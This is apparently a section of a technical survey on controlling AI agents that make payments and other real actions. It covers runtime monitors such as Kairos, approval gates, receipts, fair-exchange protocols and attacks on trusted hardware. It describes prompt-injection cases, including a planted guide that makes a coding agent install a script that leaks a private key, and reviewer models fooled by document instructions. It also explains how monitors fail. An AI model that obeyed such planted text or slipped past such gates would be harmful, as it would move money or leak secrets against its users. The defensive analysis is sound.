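An agent that can write and run its own programs can do some things without a named tool. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, October 2026) therefore places the monitor around the whole computer that the agent uses. The agent runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one, and can affect the working files or the internet only through channels that the monitor controls. Whether the agent calls a tool or runs a program it has just written, the monitor receives the same file operations and network requests.

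At this position, the monitor observes everything but has less information about what each action means. It can detect that a program is trying to send data to a bank's address, but it can't determine which tool made the request or what each part of it was for. David and colleagues describe a similar problem at a lower level, where an operating system can determine which computer an encrypted request goes to but not whether the request reads or changes data. Enforcing a rule about payments therefore requires a gate that can read payment instructions.

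For each event *e*, given the history σ so far, Kairos chooses one of three responses:

$$\delta(\sigma,e)=\begin{cases}\text{REFUSE} & \text{if a rule forbids } e\\ \text{RELEASE} & \text{if the policy vouches for } e\\ \text{DEFER} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The policy approves an event if the values that control it come from a trusted source and its destination may receive the data it carries. For the invoice, it would release a payment if the account number appears in the employee's request, and defer it if the number appears only in an email. Kairos cannot follow a value through the language model, so it compares the model's input text with its output text. An agent that deliberately disguised values could defeat this comparison, and Hempel and colleagues exclude that case from their claims about which actions Kairos approves. Their guarantee that nothing leaves without a release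 still applies to such an agent.

Deferring an action lets Kairos wait for more evidence. How it does this depends on the action:

- **Changes to files** go into a separate layer that only the agent can see. Kairos later merges the layer into the real files or discards it.
- **Requests that change something elsewhere**, such as sending a message, wait at the edge of the system. The agent receives a stand-in reply and carries on.
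- **Requests whose answer the agent needs**, such as fetching a web page, cannot wait, so Kairos has to decide before it sends them.

Anything the agent does after a deferral may depend on the held action, so Kairos holds later actions with it. Kairos must settle the group before anything based on a stand-in reply leaves the system, and no later than the end of the task. If Kairos refuses an action, it notifies the agent, which would otherwise continue as if the action had succeeded.

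Hempel and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a coding agent that reads a guide from an untrusted website. The guide tells the agent to install a small script that runs whenever it saves its work. Many legitimate projects use such scripts, so a monitor that had to decide at once would either disrupt normal work or allow a possible attack. Kairos holds the script. When the agent next saves its work, the script runs and tries to send a private key to an outsider. The policy blocks the transfer, and Kairos discards the script. A monitor that can hold an event and release it later can enforce strictly more properties than one that can only allow events or halt the program.

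### Who decides the doubtful cases?

A reviewer must decide whether to allow each deferred action. Hempel and colleagues call it an oracle, but "reviewer" fits better here because it judges actions rather than reporting facts. The reviewer can be a person or another program. In their tests, it was a language model that compared each deferred action with the user's request.

The tests used AgentDojo again, but with GPT-4.1 as the agent and a different attack. Kairos reduced the attack success rate from 47.0 to 2.7 per cent. With Kairos, the agent completed 85.1 per cent of ordinary tasks, compared with 82.7 per cent without a defence, a difference of about two tasks in 97. Attack success hardly changed when Hempel and colleagues removed the reviewer and refused every doubtful action, so the fixed policy provided the security in these tests. Without the reviewer, however, the agent completed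 only 42.7 per cent of ordinary tasks.

Kairos performed less well on longer tasks with unpredictable steps. On a benchmark of these tasks, it reduced successful attacks from 37.8 to 1.7 per cent, but also reduced the share of user tasks completed under attack from 55.5 to 37.1 per cent. Tasks that had to continue past one held action succeeded about 90 per cent as often as usual, while those with two or more succeeded only 62 per cent as often.

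The reviewer can also be attacked, because it has to read untrusted material to judge the actions that rely on it. When an attacker repeatedly rewrote the planted instructions to get past Kairos, 8.8 per cent of attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4 per cent without a defence. The successful attacks involved tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the reviewer mistook the document's instructions for the user's. An agent told to pay an invoice as written is vulnerable in the same way. The simulated attacker learned only whether each attempt had worked, so one who knew the reviewer well might succeed more often.

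Kairos limits the damage by giving the reviewer little authority. The reviewer decides only deferred actions and can never release an action that a rule forbids. A company could therefore forbid payments above 50,000 euros, and the reviewer could not release one even if misled by a document. The tested policies contained no such rules.

The benchmarks simulate their tools, so these security tests gave Kairos a translated version of each tool call and did not attack the virtual machine itself. Hempel and colleagues measured only the speed of the real boundary, which added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 to each network request. The reviewer increased the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) by 18 per cent on ordinary tasks and 34 per cent under attack.

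### Comparing the three positions

| Position | Attack or fault tests | Ordinary tasks completed | Added time | Must be true for the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call (Palumbo and colleagues) | Successful attacks fell from 14.1 to 0.9% | Fell from 83.7 to 62.5% | Under 1 ms per decision, 1.8 s per run | Every relevant action goes through a connected call, and the recorded history is accurate. |
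| Credential (He and Yu) | No invalid action in 9,000 injected cases | Not measured | 28 ms or 137 ms per change | The target rejects everyone except the broker. |
| Edge of the system (Hempel and colleagues) | Successful attacks fell from 47.0 to 2.7% | 82.7% before, 85.1% after | 1–2 ms per operation, plus the reviewer's time | The monitored channels are the only ones. |

The figures do not show which position is safest, because the two AgentDojo tests used different agents and attacks, and the broker's test used prepared faults instead of a running agent.

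The positions also complement each other. The credential matters most for the invoice, because an agent without one cannot pay it, whatever programs it writes. A gate at the tool call can apply detailed rules about suppliers and amounts. A gate at the edge adds protection against actions that nobody thought to make a tool for, such as sending the company's price list to a competitor.

### Do approval pauses stop an agent?

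Many developers rely on the controls that come with an agent framework, the ready-made software they use to build agents. These controls usually include a pause for human approval, a way to cancel a run, and a time limit. In July 2026, *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested whether these controls stop actions as their names suggest.

None of the six widely used frameworks enforced all of its controls. Five can require a person's approval before an action, but in all five the action could go ahead while the person was still deciding, so a rejection could come too late. In some frameworks, actions also took effect after a cancellation or a time limit, or ran twice when a paused run resumed. The frameworks differ considerably in design, so the problem is not a single programmer's mistake.

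Khan then connected four language models to one of the frameworks and ran three tasks that tended to expose the problem. In 215 of 1,200 runs, or 18 per cent, an action took effect during the approval pause. The rate ranged from zero for one model to 44 per cent for another. The problem would be less common in general than in these tasks. On customer-service tasks that other researchers had written, the models mostly avoided it because they usually took important actions one at a time, but the framework did nothing to ensure that they did.

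Khan's repair is a separate program called SoundGate. Before a tool takes an important action, it must get a release from SoundGate. SoundGate holds the action until a person decides, and blocks actions that the person has rejected, that have already run, or that belong to a cancelled run. With the same models and tasks, no action took effect during the pause in any of the 1,200 runs.

Without further restrictions, the gate depends on developers remembering to connect every tool to it. If they forget one, it acts without permission and nobody notices. Khan therefore had the operating system block the tools' network access to everything except SoundGate. A forgotten tool then produces an error the first time somebody uses it, instead of taking an unapproved action. Khan confirmed this with five of the frameworks. Blocking network access doesn't cover shared files or communication between programs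 on the same computer, which need their own restrictions. A real payment would also need a component outside the blocked area to send the released instruction to the bank, and the company would have to trust that component.

In 20 customer-service conversations, SoundGate released all 20 legitimate changes and typically added about one millisecond to each. Each change received immediate approval, so the measured delay does not include the time a person would need to decide.

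### Trusted tools inside the company

Complete mediation blocks requests from anyone not on the gate's list, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who controls a program on the list.

The Binance theft of October 2026 appears to be a case of this kind. According to Cabral's report on the company's investigation, the attackers used fake job interviews and a hijacked Binance AI tool. Binance's own systems signed the attackers' transactions, so the signatures were genuine and better key security would not have been enough.

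Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because it uses its own legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none. Saltzer and Schroeder's requirement to identify the source of every request is hard to meet here, because the program's signature identifies the program that sent the request but not who caused the program to send it.

A model that reads emails or documents can encounter a planted instruction wherever it runs. Companies tend to trust their internal tools more than the agents that deal with outsiders, but ownership is a poor reason to trust an AI tool more. Hempel and colleagues assume that the agent may be fully hostile, and He and Yu allow no agent to hold a lasting credential. Both positions make as much sense for an internal assistant as for an agent that a supplier can contact.

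A tool can also have authority that doesn't appear in any list of permissions. Suppose the company uses a second AI tool to update its supplier register. This tool cannot make payments, but it can change the account number that the checkers and the payment service look up. Anyone who hijacks it can redirect the next 40,000-euro payment, and every approval will still be in order. To prevent this, the company would have to put changes to the register behind a gate as well.

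Firm limits reduce losses even when nobody recognises the attack. If the payment service caps total payments at 50,000 euros a day and the company checks its bank statement every two days, a hijacked tool can cost the company about 100,000 euros before somebody sees the first bad payment. The limit has to be in the payment service or at the bank, where the tool cannot raise it.

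## How can anyone know what the action did?

Even if every payment goes through the gate and only the approved one can run, the company still has to find out what happened. The gate authorises the payment, the payment service sends the instruction, the bank carries it out, and the payment has its intended effect of getting the money to the supplier and settling the debt. Each step can happen without the next. The bank may reject the instruction, or it may credit an account that the supplier no longer uses. The gate's records cover only the authorisation.

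How difficult the other events are to confirm depends on the action:

| Action | Sent | Carried out | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token transfer | The network receives the signed transaction. | The network adds it to the blockchain. | The recipient holds the tokens, according to the same blockchain. |
| Bank payment | The payment service instructs the bank. | The bank debits one account and credits another. | The right supplier has the money. |
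| Parcel | The sender hands it to a carrier. | The carrier leaves it at the address. | The buyer has the right goods, undamaged. |
| Valve | A controller sends the command to close. | The motor turns. | The liquid stops flowing. |

A token transfer is easy to verify because holding a token just means having an entry on the blockchain. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026) describes the record left by x402, a protocol agents use to pay for online services. On the Base blockchain, the contract that manages the USDC token emits a particular event for every completed payment, and anyone can look it up. But if the agent was buying a weather forecast, the blockchain does not show whether the forecast arrived. The payment may not even reflect a real sale, since one operator can control both the paying and the receiving wallets.

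For the other three actions, the effect lies outside the record, and somebody has to report it.

### The tool's answer and the tool's effect

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) is a specification for gates that check an agent's tool calls. It distinguishes a tool's output, which is the value it returns, from its effect, which is what changes in other systems. It states that a gate may allow an action based on its expected output without accounting for its actual effect.

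An AARM gate controls which tools an agent calls and with what parameters. The specification classifies the tools as "partially trusted" because the gate can't stop a tool from ignoring its parameters or prevent bugs inside it. If a payment service has a bug that drops the last digit of every amount, the gate can approve a correct call for 40,000 euros and the supplier will receive 4,000.

The gap also affects later decisions. AARM requires a gate to judge each action against the history of the session, which grows as follows:

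$$C_n = C_{n-1} \cup \{a_n, o_n, \delta_n\}$$

Here *C_n* is the history after action *n*, *a_n* is the action, *o_n* is the output, and *δ_n* stands for signals the gate derives, such as how sensitive the data was. The formula omits the action's effect because the gate does not observe it.

Suppose the payment service returns "success" and the bank rejects the transfer the next morning. The history now contains a payment that never happened, and a gate that checks for duplicates may refuse a second attempt. If the service instead reports a failure although the money has moved, the agent may pay twice. A payment service therefore needs an "unknown" status as well as "paid" and "failed". While the status is unknown, the service should check that instruction number with the bank and not send a new instruction.

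### When a prediction becomes a record

Some gates predict an action's result before allowing it. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, describe the usual procedure. When the agent requests tool call *t_k* in state *s_k*, the monitor calculates the next state from a model Δ of the tools:

$$s'_{k+1} = \Delta(s_k, t_k)$$

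If the policy forbids the predicted state, the monitor blocks the call and keeps the old state. Otherwise the tool runs, and the monitor stores its prediction as the new current state. The procedure does not check whether the tool did what the model predicted.

Suppose the company has 100,000 euros in its account and a policy against overdrafts. The monitor allows the payment of 40,000 euros and records a balance of 60,000. But the payment service sends the instruction twice, so the real balance is 20,000. The agent then asks to pay another supplier 50,000 euros. The monitor again applies its policy correctly. It predicts a balance of 10,000 and allows the payment, which leaves the account 30,000 euros overdrawn.

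Solko-Breslin and colleagues address part of the problem by making the prediction uncertain. Take a tool that removes confidential details from documents before an agent emails them. An ordinary monitor would record each document as clean once the tool had run. In their method, an engineer first tests the tool on representative documents and calculates an upper bound on its failure rate. With no failures in 100 tests, the bound at 95 per cent confidence is

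$$1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.030$$

or about 3 per cent. The monitor carries this figure forward and blocks an action if the total probability of a violation exceeds a set limit. It doesn't assume that failures are independent, because a tool that misses one kind of secret may miss it every time. After ten documents, the probability that at least one still contains a secret could then be as high as 30 per cent, compared with 26 per cent if the failures were independent.

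These figures hold only if attackers can't influence when the tool fails, which Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume but do not test. An attacker who knew the tool missed text in scanned images would send scanned images, and the measured 3 per cent would no longer apply.

A fresh reading, when available, is safer than a stored prediction. Ciliberto and colleagues' Airlock takes a fresh reading after every call. Comparing the reading with the prediction can also expose a faulty model, so the gate can stop before the next action. The stand-in replies that Kairos gives an agent while holding an action are also predictions, but temporary. However, whatever supplies a fresh reading is another oracle.

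### Who signs the receipt?

AARM requires a signed receipt for every action, covering the request, the identities involved, the gate's decision and the outcome. The receipt is good evidence of the decision, because the gate made that decision itself. But the gate normally has to copy the outcome from the tool's response, and Errico lists tool outputs among the things a gate should not trust. The signature therefore doesn't show that the reported outcome is true.

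*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) presents PunkGo, a system that keeps a log of agents' actions on the user's own computer. It stores the hashes of the entries in a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until a single one, the root, remains, so changing any entry changes the root. Proving that an entry belongs to a log of 10,000 takes 14 hashes, or 448 bytes. When Zhang altered one of five entries directly in the database, the check against the original root detected the change.

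The log's content is less certain. When an agent runs a program, PunkGo does not run or monitor it. The agent submits hashes of the input and output and a code showing whether the program ended with an error. PunkGo checks that these have the right format, but not that they match what happened. An agent could report a backup it never made, and the log would preserve the false entry. Zhang acknowledges this and argues that the log is still valuable in a dispute because it establishes who reported what, when, and under whose authority.

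A receipt from the payment service has the same status. It is the actuator's own account of what it did, so confirming the outcome requires another oracle. The company could check the bank statement for the debit and ask the supplier about the credit. But the supplier has a reason to deny being paid, since a denial might bring a second payment. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, in *Fair Exchange*, describe a similar difficulty with items that lose their value over time. Only the recipient knows when such an item arrived, and a recipient who truthfully says it came too late can't prove it.

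A second report helps only if whoever controls the actuator does not also control that report. The best-known case where this condition was not met is Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010. It damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz by taking over the industrial controllers that ran them. The operators' readings came through the same controllers, so Stuxnet could record readings from normal operation and replay them while it damaged the equipment. The operators' screens showed nothing wrong. International inspectors did notice that the plant was replacing an unusual number of centrifuges, which they could observe without relying on the controllers.

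For the valve, the equivalent is a flow meter further down the pipe that reports through separate equipment. For the invoice, the company should fetch the statement directly from the bank, because a statement that arrives through the payment service could be as false as the service's own receipt.

### Why can two strangers not swap safely?

Better reports would tell the company whether something had gone wrong, but it would rather ensure that it pays only if the goods are delivered. The supplier likewise wants to be sure of payment if it hands over the goods. Computer scientists call this fair exchange. *Digital currency hardware wallets and the essence of money* (2022) uses N. Asokan's 1998 definition, under which either both sides end up with the item they expected or neither learns anything more about the other's item. It cites Pagnia and Gärtner's 1999 work for the result that two parties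 cannot guarantee this without a third party.

Pagnia and colleagues trace the argument to a 1980 proof by Even and Yacobi. Suppose Alice and Bob want to swap digital files but don't trust each other, and some protocol guarantees fairness by having them exchange messages in rounds.

1. There must be a first round, *n*, after which Alice has received enough to obtain Bob's file.
2. Bob does not trust Alice, so he takes part in round *n* only if he obtained her file in an earlier round.
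3. Before round *n*, Bob therefore has Alice's file and she does not have his. If he stops there, the exchange is unfair, which contradicts the guarantee.

Splitting the files into smaller pieces doesn't help, because one side still finishes first. Alice can't protect herself by waiting either, because on a network with unlimited delays she can't tell a slow connection from a partner who has left. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that even with a known limit on delays, no solution exists unless there is an identified participant whom everyone can trust in advance.

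The simplest method that uses a third party is for both sides to send it their items. The third party checks the items against what each side ordered and forwards them only if both are right. Optimistic protocols involve the third party only when something goes wrong, in which case it must be able to produce the missing item or revoke the one already delivered. Pagnia and colleagues therefore recommend that the owner of a revocable item send it first.

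Checking the items may be harder than exchanging them. A third party can compare a software package with a published hash, but it can't easily check a promise of "high performance". In the invoice example, the third party would have to open the boxes, which would make it an oracle for the quality of the goods.

A blockchain can sometimes take the third party's place. If both items are digital assets on one blockchain, a smart contract can make both transfers or neither. *Decentralized Fair Exchange with Advertising* (2025) describes the blockchain as the arbiter in such a swap. A swap between separate blockchains still needs a third party. *SoK: Communication Across Distributed Ledgers* (Zamyatin et al.) connects communication between blockchains to fair exchange and shows that such communication is impossible without a trusted third party. KelpDAO's bridge used a single verifier as that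 third party.

### Goods that a program can check

A smart contract can also help to sell some digital goods that are not themselves on the blockchain. *Recurring Contingent Service Payment* (2022) notes that blockchain-based exchange protocols mainly cover swaps of two digital items, or of a digital item for coins. One such method is the zero-knowledge contingent payment, which the Bitcoin developer Gregory Maxwell proposed in 2011. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The sale works as follows:

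1. The seller encrypts the file with a key *k* and sends the buyer the encrypted file and the hash *h* = *H*(*k*).
2. The seller adds a zero-knowledge proof that the key behind *h* decrypts the file, and that the result passes the buyer's test.
3. The buyer locks the payment in a contract. The contract pays the seller for publishing a key whose hash is *h*, and returns the money if no such key appears before a deadline.
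4. The seller publishes *k* to collect the money, and the buyer uses *k* to open the file.

The buyer must commit the money before getting the key, and the seller can collect it only by revealing the key. In 2016, Maxwell used the method to buy the solution to a Sudoku puzzle. The method is consistent with the impossibility result because the blockchain acts as the third party, holding the money and enforcing the deadline.

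The method requires a test that a program can run, such as checking a Sudoku solution against the rules. No short program can decide whether a translation reads well. The method fails for deliveries of goods for more basic reasons. Nobody can encrypt a pallet so that it becomes usable at the moment of payment, and a proof about digital data cannot show that a lorry has arrived. The contract would have to rely on a delivery report, so the oracle problem would remain.

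### Agents that pay for services

Agents already buy digital services from sellers they know nothing about. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) lists four protocols for such payments: x402 from Coinbase, the Machine Payments Protocol from Stripe and Tempo Labs, Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol. x402 carries by far the most traffic. *A402* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) reports that x402 handled more than 100 million payments totaling 24 million dollars within seven months of its launch in May 2025, an average of less than 25 cents each.

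x402 is named after the web status code 402 ("Payment Required"). In the sequence that Li and colleagues describe, the agent requests a service, receives the price, signs a payment and sends the request again. A company called a facilitator checks the payment. The seller does the work, the facilitator submits the payment to the blockchain, and the seller delivers the result once the network confirms the payment.

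This order puts both sides at risk because the seller does the work before payment is certain and the agent pays before it has the result. A seller who fails or cheats at the last step keeps the payment. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) adds that none of x402's three standard payment schemes includes a hold that lapses if the seller fails to deliver. Any refund is a separate payment that the seller has to make.

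*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) reproduced a failure in each direction. The first occurred in an x402 scheme where the buyer deposits money once and signs a voucher for each request. The seller checked a correctly signed voucher and delivered the service, but could not collect because the claim exceeded the available balance. The remedy is to reserve the money before delivering the service. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) likewise recommends releasing a service only after the funds are reserved or the payment is final.

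In the other failure, the Machine Payments Protocol accepted a payment, but the delivery then ended in an error. A simple retry started a new purchase, so the buyer paid twice. Retrying the delivery with the original payment credential avoided the second charge. The proposed fix is to create a lasting record of what the buyer is owed as soon as the payment goes through, so the seller can deliver later or compensate the buyer. These failures were reproduced in a test setting, so they do not show how often real agents lose money this way.

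Escrow is one way to connect payment and delivery. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes how some agents receive x402 payments through a shared escrow contract, which passes the money on in a later transfer. In these cases, the x402 record shows only that the client funded the job, not that the seller has received the money or done the work.

Li and colleagues' system, A402, goes further by using a signature that the seller can complete only with a secret number. Completing the signature reveals that number to the buyer. If the number unlocks the encrypted result, the seller can't collect the money without handing over the result, much as in a zero-knowledge contingent payment. A402 replaces the zero-knowledge proof with a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that can attest which program it is running. The prototype handled up to 2,875 requests a second,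 with a delay of about 0.35 seconds.

The guarantee assumes that the hardware is sound and that its manufacturer's attestation service is honest. It also covers only work that a program can do inside the processor. A seller using A402 could offer a calculation with this guarantee, but for a parcel delivery the guarantee could cover at most the carrier's statement that the parcel had arrived.

### Limiting the loss when delivery fails

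Where nobody can guarantee a fair exchange, the parties can still limit the damage. The main methods for the 40,000-euro invoice are:

| Method | How it would work | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Escrow | A third party holds the money until the goods arrive. | The third party is dishonest or accepts a false delivery report. |
| Staged release | The company pays in parts as deliveries arrive. | One side stops after receiving a part. |
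| Reconciliation | The company compares approvals, receipts and bank statements. | It finds the error after the money has gone. |
| Reversal | The bank or card company takes the payment back. | The time limit has passed, or the recipient has emptied the account. |
| Compensation | Somebody pays for the loss. | The claim is false, or the responsible party can't pay. |

Escrow suits a single large purchase. It still needs a delivery report, but an error is easier to correct while a neutral party holds the money. Somebody also has to decide what happens when the two sides disagree, or the money could stay locked up indefinitely.

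Staged release requires less trust in a third party. If the supplier sends the goods in ten equal lots and the company pays 4,000 euros after each, the supplier never has more than one unpaid lot at risk. The company can still refuse to pay for the last lot, as expected from the impossibility argument. The prospect of future business may prevent that, but offers little protection between strangers. Many goods also can't usefully be divided, since nine tenths of a machine may be worthless.

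Reconciliation works best when every payment has a unique number that appears in all the records. An approval without a debit suggests a failed transfer, a debit without an approval suggests that payments can bypass the gate, and two debits for one approval suggest a faulty retry. An agent could compare the records every hour, but it should read the bank's records directly and be unable to change them.

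Reversing an action can restore the starting position, but whoever controls the reversal must be monitored too. Pagnia and colleagues point out that a party must not be able to revoke its own item, because otherwise the company could take the goods and then cancel its payment. They also note that many payments can be reversed only for a few weeks.

Pagnia and colleagues rank compensation below delivering or revoking the original item, because the injured party does not get what it wanted. Compensation also invites fraud, because a buyer who already has the goods can profit by collecting 40,000 euros in compensation but gains nothing from a second copy of a file. They rank all of these remedies above a lawsuit when the parties' own system can apply them automatically.

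Some effects can't be reversed. Errico's examples include sent emails and leaked data, and Pagnia and colleagues observe that the recipient of a digital item can always keep a private copy. Compensation may cover the financial loss but can't make the information secret again. A chemical that escapes through an open valve is equally hard to recover. When a task includes such an action, a company can put the reversible steps first. An agent that has to reserve a meeting room and send confidential plans to the participants should reserve the room first, because it can cancel the reservation if something is wrong but can't recall the plans.

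## Can trusted hardware or cryptographic proofs close the gap?

Under the remedies so far, the company still has to trust that whoever hosts the gate runs the agreed program, that the delivery status came from the carrier, and that the payment service calculated its instruction correctly. Trusted execution environments, proofs of where web data came from, and proofs of computation can each replace one of these assumptions with a check that an outsider can repeat, but none of them can verify what physically happened at the loading bay.

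### How can a distant party check which program is running?

Suppose a cloud company hosts the invoice gate. Its customer wants to know that nobody has swapped the gate for a program that approves everything. If the gate runs in a trusted execution environment, the customer can find out by remote attestation. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain how this works on AMD's server processors, where the protected area holds a whole virtual machine:

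1. While the virtual machine loads, a security processor on the chip calculates a hash, the measurement, from the memory pages that go into it.
2. Once the gate is running, it requests a report. The security processor signs one that contains the measurement, the firmware versions and 64 bytes of the gate's choosing. The signing key comes from secrets fused into this particular chip.
3. The customer checks AMD's certificate for the key, then the signature, then the contents. The measurement has to equal a value that the customer has calculated in advance from the agreed program.

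The measurement is a chain of hashes. If *p_i* is the content of page *i*, and *m_i* its address, type and permissions, then

$$d_i = H(d_{i-1},\, H(p_i),\, m_i)$$

Changing one byte, or loading two pages in a different order, changes the final value. The 64 bytes connect the report to later approvals. If they contain the hash of a public key the gate has just generated, signatures under that key come from the attested program, as long as the private key stays inside.

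Attestation identifies a program but does not show that the program works correctly, so a gate with a faulty voting rule still has a valid measurement. The measurement covers only what the machine loaded at the start, not code that the gate downloads later or a subsequent break-in. Attestation also does not check whether inputs are true, so a false delivery report enters the protected area like any other message.

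Verifying a report is quick. Measurements in *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) imply that it took about 14 milliseconds on one Intel system and about 120 milliseconds when a remote Microsoft service did the verification.

The customer now has to trust AMD's chips, firmware and key management. Asad and colleagues, who work for a confidential computing company, call this a smaller and more concentrated set of trusted parties than an entire cloud company. But the customer still has to trust whoever houses the server not to attack it physically, and that is usually the cloud company whose software the design treats as hostile.

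### Attacks for less than 1,000 dollars

In 2025, researchers showed that physical attacks on such hardware had become cheap. All three of the following attacks require somebody to attach a device to the server's memory:

| Attack | Result | Equipment | Vendors' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Broke the protection of Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on servers with older memory | About $50 | Both call it out of scope; AMD plans no fix |
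| WireTap | Extracted an Intel server's attestation key within 45 minutes | Up to about $1,000 | Intel calls it out of scope |
| TEE.fail | Extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers with current memory, and signing keys from a protected machine on an AMD server | Under $1,000 | Intel calls it out of scope; AMD plans no fix |

Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the Battering RAM and WireTap attacks at 50 to 1,000 dollars. *Poster* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), a summary of TEE.fail by its developers, says earlier work had put the cost of equipment for this kind of attack at around 170,000 dollars.

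An extracted attestation key does more damage than a single stolen secret because whoever holds it can sign a report for any program, running on any unprotected computer, and the report will pass the remote party's checks. Chuang and colleagues used forged reports to pass Nvidia's attestation check while running work on graphics processors outside the protected environment.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research does not change Intel's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position. Both vendors had said this in advance, but many customers used the hardware as if it protected against these attacks. Some blockchain networks let anyone join with a machine that passes attestation, wherever it is located, so the attacker can be the machine's owner. Chuang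 and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it cannot fix the memory encryption of existing processors with an update.

Attacks published in 2026 weakened the guarantee further, and some of them require no device attached to the memory. In May, Shen and Qin (*Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, 2026) used software alone to extract the root attestation secret from AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors. An attacker with that secret can forge reports that claim any firmware version, so requiring the latest firmware does not protect customers on those chips. AMD has patched the attack's entry point.

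De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) disclosed the DDRop attack in September. It requires one brief visit to the server and $159 in parts. On TDX, Intel's current technology for protecting virtual machines, the attack let a machine containing a backdoor pass attestation as trusted. Intel's optional stronger memory protection does not prevent this forgery.

In November, a team at ETH Zurich published Mior, an attack that also makes a malicious machine's attestation reports describe a harmless one. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the attacker must control the server's virtualisation software and its start-up firmware, and AMD's design is supposed to withstand an attacker with that control. The team demonstrated the attack on one current processor. AMD treats this as a flaw to repair, listing a firmware fix dated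 August and planning to send server makers a further update in December.

These were laboratory demonstrations, and a guarded data centre is harder to enter than a laboratory. But because of them, a valid report is now strong evidence about the program only if the customer also knows who has had access to the machine.

### Proving who looks after the machine

Sakurai accepts that repairing the hardware is not realistic in 2026 and proposes certifying who holds the machine. An organisation that guards its servers well signs a certificate for each processor's unique identifier. The customer performs the usual attestation, then checks that the identifier in the attestation report matches one in the organisation's certificates. An attacker with a key stolen from another machine fails this check, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to that machine's identifier. The check adds about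 5 milliseconds. Intel offers a similar scheme for its own processors.

This works against outsiders, but Sakurai excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's servers. De Meulemeester and colleagues list such people as possible attackers, including technicians with access to the racks and anyone who handles a server in transit. The customer adopted the technology to avoid trusting the host, but must still trust it at least to restrict physical access and vet its staff.

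Ciliberto and colleagues let anyone host the Airlock, the gate that checks a proof for every tool call, because the parties check what runs and not who runs it. After the attacks of 2025 and 2026, two parties with much money at stake should also check who runs it.

A client also needs to know that the machine it checked is the one it is talking to. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden that found a client can verify a genuine server but encrypt its data for a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.

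### Why can't the supplier just save the web page?

Suppose the carrier's website lists the parcel as delivered, and the supplier wants to prove this to the gate. A screenshot is easy to fake. The supplier's browser checks the website's certificate when it opens an encrypted connection, but after that the browser and the website authenticate their messages with shared secret keys. Anyone who holds such a key can produce a valid authentication code for any text. The supplier could therefore have forged the carrier's message, so even a complete recording of the session doesn't prove to anyone else what the website sent.

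Town Crier, which Fan Zhang and colleagues presented in 2016, solves this with trusted hardware. A program in an Intel SGX environment opens the connection, reads the page and signs the result with a key that exists only inside that environment. The supplier never holds the connection's keys. Users of the data check by remote attestation that the right program is running, so they must trust the hardware. An attacker with a stolen attestation key could fake the contents of any web page. Intel has also stopped developing SGX and promises security updates until the early 2030s, according to Antipov's *Конец эпохи SGX* (2026).

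DECO, which Fan Zhang and other colleagues published in 2020, needs no special hardware. A verifier takes part while the supplier's connection is open, and the two of them split the authentication key:

$$k = k_{\text{supplier}} + k_{\text{verifier}}$$

Neither the supplier nor the verifier can produce the website's authentication codes alone. The supplier receives the page and must commit to it, for instance by sending a hash, before the verifier reveals its share of the key, so the supplier cannot swap in a different page afterward. The supplier can then give a zero-knowledge proof about the content, such as "this bank balance exceeds 40,000 euros", without revealing the balance. The website does not have to cooperate or know that this is happening.

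A DECO proof took seconds to produce on 2020 computers, and several companies now offer similar services under the name zkTLS. The larger drawback is that anyone outside the session has to trust the verifier, because a supplier and verifier who collude hold the whole key and can forge the page.

Both methods prove which website served the data and when. Like a signature, they do not prove that the data is true. The carrier's page will show "delivered" even if the driver left an empty box. Some websites also publish text that users enter, so a dishonest supplier can post the text and then prove that the website served it. The proof must also cover enough of the page, since "delivered" is useless without the parcel number next to it.

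In the KelpDAO theft, a proof of origin would have shown, correctly, that the corrupted servers reported the invented transaction.

The methods are more useful for checking the payment afterwards. The company could use a DECO-style proof to show the supplier that its bank's website lists the debit, without disclosing the rest of the statement. The bank's website is about as good a source as anyone can get for what the bank has recorded.

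### Can a proof show that an AI model decided correctly?

A proof of computation shows that a particular program, given a particular input, produces a particular output. Somebody else can check the proof without rerunning the program, often in much less time. With a zero-knowledge proof, the program can even use data that stays secret, such as a company's model weights. Suppose the company has published a commitment *c*, which fixes the weights *W* without revealing them. For an input *x* and output *y*, the statement is

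$$\exists W:\ \mathrm{Commit}(W)=c \;\land\; f_W(x)=y$$

If a model refuses a supplier's invoice, the supplier could thus confirm that the company used the model it had promised, not a cheaper one, and did not change the answer.

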